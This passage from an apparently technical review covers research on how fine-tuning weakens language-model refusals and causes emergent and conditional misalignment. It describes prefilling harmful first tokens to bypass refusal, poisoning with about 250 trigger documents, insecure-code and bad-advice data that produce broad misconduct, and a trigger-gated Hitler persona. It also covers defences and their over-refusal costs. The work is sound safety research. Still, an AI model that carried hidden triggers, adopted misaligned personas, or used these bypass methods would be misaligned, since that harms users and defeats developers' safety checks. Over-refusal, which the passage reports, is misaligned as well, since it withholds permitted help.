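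Larger shares of safety data made both models safer before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but safety after Alpaca improved faster as the share grew. At very high shares, safety before Alpaca stopped improving meaningfully. A developer that tests only immediately after safety training could therefore underestimate the value of a larger share. Usefulness, which the researchers measured by how closely answers to ordinary instructions matched reference answers, gradually declined as the share grew.

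The amount of training changed along with the share. The 80% mix had 1,250 examples and the 10% mix had 10,000, so with the same number of epochs, the 80% mix would have had only an eighth as many updates. Comparing answers with reference texts could also miss refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. Such refusals rose steeply with the share in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment.

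Pham and colleagues found a large benefit when safety data made up about 1% of the mix, so the team doesn't have to aim for 10% or 20% in its later training data.

### Refusal that depends on the first few words

Refusal may also be fragile because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call such training shallow in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model complied with 68.6% of those requests, but with only 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with "I cannot". A few opening words can make even a model without safety training look fairly safe.

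Supplying the start of a harmful answer had the reverse effect. The chat model complied with none of the requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given 40.

The probability of a harmful answer h to request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. If training reduces the first factor to almost zero, the harmful answer becomes improbable even if the second factor is still 1. Once later fine-tuning changes how the model begins its answers, little prevents it from completing a harmful one.

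Qi and colleagues tried to deepen refusal by training the chat model to recover from a harmful beginning. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model was given the request and the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and was trained to continue with the refusal. In the other half, the refusal followed the request directly. Each batch had 16 of these examples and 64 ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, so safety data made up 20% of the batch.

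The deepened model continued harmfully in only 4.5% of cases after 40 harmful tokens. It also kept more of its refusals when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data:

| Later data | Harmful compliance, original chat model | Harmful compliance, deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSum (summaries) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3% | 0.9% |

This is a large benefit from 256 requests, but the experiment lacks a control model trained on the same requests with only ordinary refusals, so the additional safety training could explain some of the improvement. Guo and colleagues found no protection from 256 extra safety examples, which makes that explanation less likely, although their later fine-tuning was much harsher.

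*When deepening made models less safe*

When Zhang and colleagues combined deepening with natural responses, it raised harmful compliance after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The rate went from 58.7% to 68.8% in Qwen, from 70.1% to 74.2% in Mistral and from 60.6% to 79.5% in Llama. With stock refusals, deepening changed the final rates by about two percentage points or less.

Some deepened models lost less safety during later fine-tuning, but only because they were less safe to begin with. With stock refusals, deepened Llama's rate rose only from 77.4% to 82.0% (higher is less safe), but the model was less safe both before and after later fine-tuning than the version without deepening. Comparisons between methods should therefore consider the final rate as well as the change.

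Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the unsafe text that comes before the safe response in these examples. The starting models may also matter. Qi and colleagues began with a chat model that already refused reliably, so it only had to learn to recover. The base models had to learn both to refuse at the start and to recover later, from the same 1,000 requests. Deepening therefore seems more promising for a model that already refuses than for teaching refusal from scratch.

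### Constraining the update instead of adding data

Much of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data can happen very early. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original chat model on SAMSum, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600 steps.

This suggests starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up alone reduced harmful compliance from 23.4% to 3.8% after SAMSum and from 15.4% to 3.3% after the database queries. The evidence comes from one older model. Many training recipes already include a warm-up, so not every team would gain from adding one.

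The researchers also changed the loss function to protect the first five tokens of each answer. Their version multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

w = 2σ(βΔ)

where Δ is the log of the token's probability under the original model minus the log of its current probability. At first Δ is zero and w is 1. If training doubles a token's probability, w falls to 0.4 with the β of 2 that the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.97 with the β of 0.1 they used for later ones. With a warm-up, this method left harmful compliance after SAMSum at 3.2%, barely better than the warm-up alone.

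Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect internal activity instead of particular words. They first identify a few directions in the original model's activity that are associated with refusal. They then leave the model's weights unchanged and train small edits to its activity, minimizing

task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the activity before an edit, h′ is the activity after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty does not apply to changes in other directions, so the model can still learn the new task.

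Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless mathematics, medical questions and general instructions resulted in harmful compliance rates of 33.0% to 39.5% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5.5% with RefusalGuard. In a separate comparison that changed only the penalty weight λ, harmful compliance was 41% without the penalty, 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5, the same as before fine-tuning.

LoRA did surprisingly large damage in these experiments. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same mathematics and medical datasets, and it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Longer training or different tests could explain the difference, but RefusalGuard may help much less under milder conditions.

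### What each method costs

Safety examples can be very cheap to produce. Pham and colleagues paid about $0.70 to have GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers to about 3,000 harmful requests as refusals. The main drawbacks are lost usefulness and the access a method requires.

| Method | What the team needs | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random safety examples in the later data | A few hundred examples | Over-refusal rises with the number |
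| Selected refusals (Pham and colleagues) | The same, plus labels for response type and category of harm | Over-refusal also rises with the number |
| Natural responses (Zhang and colleagues) | Control of the original safety training and a chat model with weakened refusals | Little change in over-refusal: 9.6%, compared with 9.2% for stock refusals |
| Deepened refusals (Qi and colleagues) | Harmful answers to the training requests and an extra round of training | Win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5% |
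| Warm-up (Qi and colleagues) | Control of the learning rate | No measurable loss on the new tasks |
| Protected first tokens (Qi and colleagues) | Control of the loss function and the original model's probabilities | Accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4% instead of 41.7% |
| RefusalGuard (Asif and Amiri) | Access to the model's internal activity | Accuracy on the new tasks was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower than with LoRA |

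A team that uploads data to another company's fine-tuning service may control little besides the examples, so it may be limited to the first two methods. A team that runs its own training can start with a warm-up and a few hundred varied refusals, then test whether it needs a more resource-intensive method.

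## How much contrary data overturns a norm

The fine-tuning data in the last two sections were harmless and weakened refusal only as a side effect. A training mix can also contain examples that directly break a norm, because contractors make mistakes, machine-written answers contain errors, or an attacker plants them. A developer needs to know how many such examples it takes to change a model's behavior, and whether the change spreads beyond the subject of those examples.

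### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The change often spreads to unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests for which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

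Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on whether the assistant's action makes sense without assuming bad intentions.

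"Emergent Misalignment" compared models trained on 500, 2,000 and 6,000 distinct examples of insecure code. The smaller sets were repeated so that every model trained for the same number of steps, and a model trained on 500 examples saw each one 12 times. Models trained on fewer distinct examples showed less broad misconduct, so repetition did not make up for the missing examples. This may be because a model can fit a few hundred examples by learning their details, while thousands of different ones favor a general tendency. The test covers only one kind of bad data, so 500 should not be taken as a safe limit for other kinds.

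In these experiments, a judge model typically scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. As in tests of refusal, the misalignment rates depend on the judge and the cut-offs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the rates are also sensitive to the small set of questions.

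### Raising the share of bad answers

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. This is the reverse of the earlier result, in which health conversations improved conduct in coding.

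The researchers then kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. Mild broad misconduct appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code examples (4,500) were insecure. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower limit, because earlier data-poisoning studies had changed models' behavior with much smaller shares.

Changes inside the model appeared with less bad data than misconduct did. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misconduct, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced misconduct. When 5% of the data was bad, the feature's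 activity had already risen substantially, although the misconduct score was still zero.

A gradual internal change can look like a threshold in behavior. Suppose the misconduct rate depends on the share of bad data, s, as

rate = σ(−8 + 7s)

where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity in brackets rises steadily with s, but the rate does not:

| Share of bad data | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
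|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 27% |

A test with a few hundred answers could easily detect no misconduct at 25% and clear misconduct at 75%. The constants are invented, but the example shows why a score of zero is weak evidence that bad data had no effect.

*Is the model adopting a character?*

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad training answers more probable, but it also makes the model behave badly elsewhere. In support of this, artificially activating the toxic persona feature in the original model lowered its loss on all the wrong-advice datasets.

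*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports stronger causal evidence from Qwen2.5-14B. Before fine-tuning, the model's activations already contained a few directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice lowered broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented more than the spread of misconduct.

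Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that training changes a model's whole character. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, misconduct was more common on questions that produced internal activity in the original model closer to that produced by the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misconduct was −0.73. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. The two views may be compatible if training strengthens a character mainly in situations that resemble the bad examples.

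*Whether earlier safety training protects the model*

Safety training did little to protect GPT-4o in these fine-tuning experiments. A version without it became about as misaligned when fine-tuned on the same wrong answers. Safety training helped more in reinforcement learning, where versions of OpenAI's o3-mini without it became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained model.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, among open models trained on insecure code, those that behaved better beforehand deteriorated more (r = −0.60). This may be partly because a model with a high initial score has more room to drop. Still, the result suggests that a good score before training doesn't guarantee resistance to bad data.

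### How quickly good data reverses the change

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on good data. After 35 steps of four examples each, 140 in total, secure code had reduced the misconduct rate to 0.1% and correct health advice to 0.5%. Good data from another subject was therefore nearly enough to restore the original rate.

Recovery was less complete on a wider range of tests, where some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained more active than before the bad training.

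In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training and found that the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They trained with LoRA, whereas Wang and colleagues updated all of GPT-4o's weights, so their result also casts doubt on Wang's but does not directly refute it. Still, a team that tries to repair a model with good data should match the good answers to the bad ones in length before attributing any recovery to their content.

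### Bad data mixed with ordinary chat

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the good and bad answers responded to the same kind of request. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, which paired requests from a public dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with different shares of insecure code, with at least three seeds each. They then asked the eight standard questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to write its answer as a Python string inside a template.

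| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, GPT-4o looked safe even when 90% of the training examples were bad. With the coding prompt, it gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when 20% of the examples were bad, and it showed some misconduct when only 5% were. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, bad behavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues resembling the bad training data.

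The misconduct was still broad. The coding prompt changed the format of the answer but not the subject, and the model gave harmful answers to questions about life, power and relationships. Other cues triggered the misconduct too, including a note that the user was a Python programmer. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

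*Individual questions*

The average misconduct rate under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the pattern varied by question. On some questions, misconduct appeared abruptly above a certain share, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. For example, when asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less often at some high shares than at lower ones.

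Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and found that the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap. Even with one model, one dataset and one prompt format, the amount of bad data at which misconduct appears depends on the question, which an average over eight questions can hide.

*Poisonous recipes*

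To see whether more similar good data would help, the researchers built a dataset containing only recipes. All the fish and seafood recipes included something poisonous, and all the others were safe. They trained models on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

With a 20% share, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave misaligned answers to several plain questions even at a 10% share.

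*Good training afterwards*

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o only on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat. After 10,000 examples, misconduct was close to zero on the plain questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. The 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models), which is evidence of a small remaining effect. The effect was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

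The same test gave similar results with GPT-4.1 and with good answers to Alpaca's instructions. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some conditional misconduct remained even after training on about 43,000 good examples. These results qualify Wang and colleagues' finding of rapid recovery, because a model can return to normal on standard questions well before it does on questions that resemble its bad training data.

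*Changing what the bad examples imply*

Another approach leaves the bad answers in place but gives them an innocent explanation. This appeared to work when Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code written for legitimate purposes. But when Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on that data with the standard questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

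Inoculation prompting applies the same idea by adding an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under such an instruction. When the test repeated the instruction, 21.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong trivia answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a related DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment, including the other model's reasoning in the training data lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. The same amount of bad data can therefore cause very different amounts of misalignment, depending on how the examples explain the behavior.

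### Why the two mixes have different thresholds

Wang and colleagues paired both secure and insecure code with the same kind of programming request, so the model could not predict from the request which kind of answer would follow, whereas it could in the mix of code and chat.

The earlier formula for the odds that a problem is unanswerable also works here. If s is the share of bad examples, and a kind of request is L times as common among them as among the good ones, the odds that the training data pair it with a bad answer are

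L × s/(1 − s)

If the good and bad examples contain the same mix of requests, L is 1 and the probability of a bad answer is s, the share of bad examples. If coding requests are 1,000 times as common among the bad examples, a coding request has a 98% chance of getting a bad answer even when s is 5%. If ordinary chat is 1,000 times as common among the good examples, a chat request has less than a 1% chance of getting a bad answer even when s is 90%.

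At every share below 100% that Dubiński and colleagues tested, fitting these probabilities does little to encourage a model to behave badly in ordinary chat but strongly encourages it to write insecure code. With 100% insecure code, no good examples limit the behavior to code, which is consistent with the broad misconduct that Betley and colleagues found. But the formula describes only the training data, so it cannot predict how often a model that writes insecure code will also give bad advice about marriage.

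The share that matters is therefore the local share, meaning the share among similar requests. In one of the recipe mixes, the overall share was 20%, but the local share was 100% for fish and zero for everything else. Adding chicken recipes would lower the overall share without showing the model any safe fish recipes. The formula suggests that a developer would need to add safe fish recipes, much as preventing over-refusal requires permitted requests that contain the suspicious word. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

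The two studies also differed in training and evaluation. Wang and colleagues updated all of GPT-4o's weights in batches of 64, which gives about 94 steps for 6,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service with batches of four, which would give 1,500 steps for the same number of examples. Their learning rate setting was also ten times as high. For evaluation, Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter judge. A direct test would be to train the same model on insecure code mixed with either secure code or chat, keeping everything else constant.

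Neither study supports a single threshold for bad data. When GPT-4o was asked plain questions, misconduct appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for insecure code mixed with secure code. It did not appear even at 90% for insecure code mixed with chat.

### Which bad examples do the damage

Removing only some of the bad examples from a dataset can make misconduct more common. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of them can lower the misconduct rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers remove.

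The format of the examples also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming exercises and insecure code as requests for advice, without changing the content. The programming versions reduced broad misconduct by an average of 52.5%. This might help explain why insecure code had to make up a larger share of the data than bad health advice in OpenAI's experiment. The standard questions are conversational, so they are more like requests for health advice than programming tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of code to how they generated the data, and both explanations could be right.

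Nadaf tested whether bad data does more damage when it covers several subjects. He trained Qwen2.5-14B on the same amount of bad data each time (230,447 tokens), either from one of four subjects or spread across all of them. His main measure was the log-probability that the model assigned to a set of misaligned answers. The mixture of four subjects raised it by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm). Adding the weight changes from four single-subject models raised it by 115.6 nats, so training on the subjects together had an extra effect of about 12.6 nats.

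But a mixture of harmless data from four subjects raised the same measure by 115.2 nats, so most of the change had nothing to do with bad behavior. Bad data added only about 13 nats. The result also depended on the measure, since the comparison with the combined single-subject models reversed when Nadaf subtracted the change in the log-probability of well-behaved answers.

The models' actual answers also gave only weak evidence that spreading bad data across more subjects makes it more damaging. The mixture of four bad subjects led to 26.9% misconduct, compared with an average of 15.4% for one bad subject, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and a mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%. The harmless mixture led to 1.0%, which is good evidence that bad content mattered more than variety.

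### When the count matters and when the share does

The strongest evidence that the number of bad examples matters comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds such examples to a training set. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Each model trained on an amount of text suited to its size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

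The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. The result was almost the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. There may be a threshold between 100 and 250 documents for this behavior, but more complex behavior could require a different number. Putting many bad examples in one batch made each less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack.

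Dubiński and colleagues describe a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers based on Adolf Hitler's biography, all 90 with the same unusual formatting instruction. Without the instruction, the model behaved normally. With it, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of responses when asked its name, although the 90 examples made up only 2.9% of the data. Training took seven passes through the data, so the model saw each example seven times.

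In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for image generation. They trained the same model on image collections that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images, then had it generate 10,000 images, mostly from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

| Images in training | Unsafe images | Share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
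| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

Training on 96,000 unsafe images led to a higher rate of unsafe outputs when those images made up a larger share of the training data. An eightfold difference in the number of unsafe images had no significant effect when their share stayed the same. The share mattered only for prompts meant to produce unsafe content, since about 1% of outputs from safe prompts were unsafe whatever the training mix.

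Training also ran for 100,000 steps of 256 images in every case, so each of the 96,000 unsafe images appeared about three times with the larger collection and about 26 times with the smaller one. Repetition could therefore explain the difference. To check, the researchers trained another model with a 0.6% share for twice as long. The rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share without extending training raised it by 1.6 points. This supports the share of unsafe images, rather than repetition, as the explanation, although Friedrich and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

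Both findings can be right, for the same reason that count and share each mattered in different refusal experiments. The phrase that triggered gibberish never appeared in clean text, so gibberish followed it in 100% of training examples no matter how much clean text Souly and colleagues added. Unsafe images probably have no such unique cue. Safe images show many of the same people, objects and places, so adding more safe images lowers the unsafe share of images with that content and teaches the model to draw something else.

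The image results don't fit this account perfectly. Unsafe outputs rose by less than one percentage point as the share of unsafe training images went from 5% to 9.6%, and 16.6% of outputs were unsafe even with no unsafe images in training. Some kinds of content also had more influence than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that those images added, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

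Suppose 200 of the team's 20,000 examples are insecure coding answers, an overall share of 1%. If they are scattered among 4,000 similar coding requests, their local share is 5%. If they are the only examples that use a certain template, their share for that template is 100%, and the model might misbehave whenever a user's request resembles it. The team should therefore check each data source separately and run its usual safety questions in that source's format. If the team doesn't know which examples are bad, it may not guess which cue triggers the misbehavior, so Dubiński and colleagues also suggest automated searches such as SURF.
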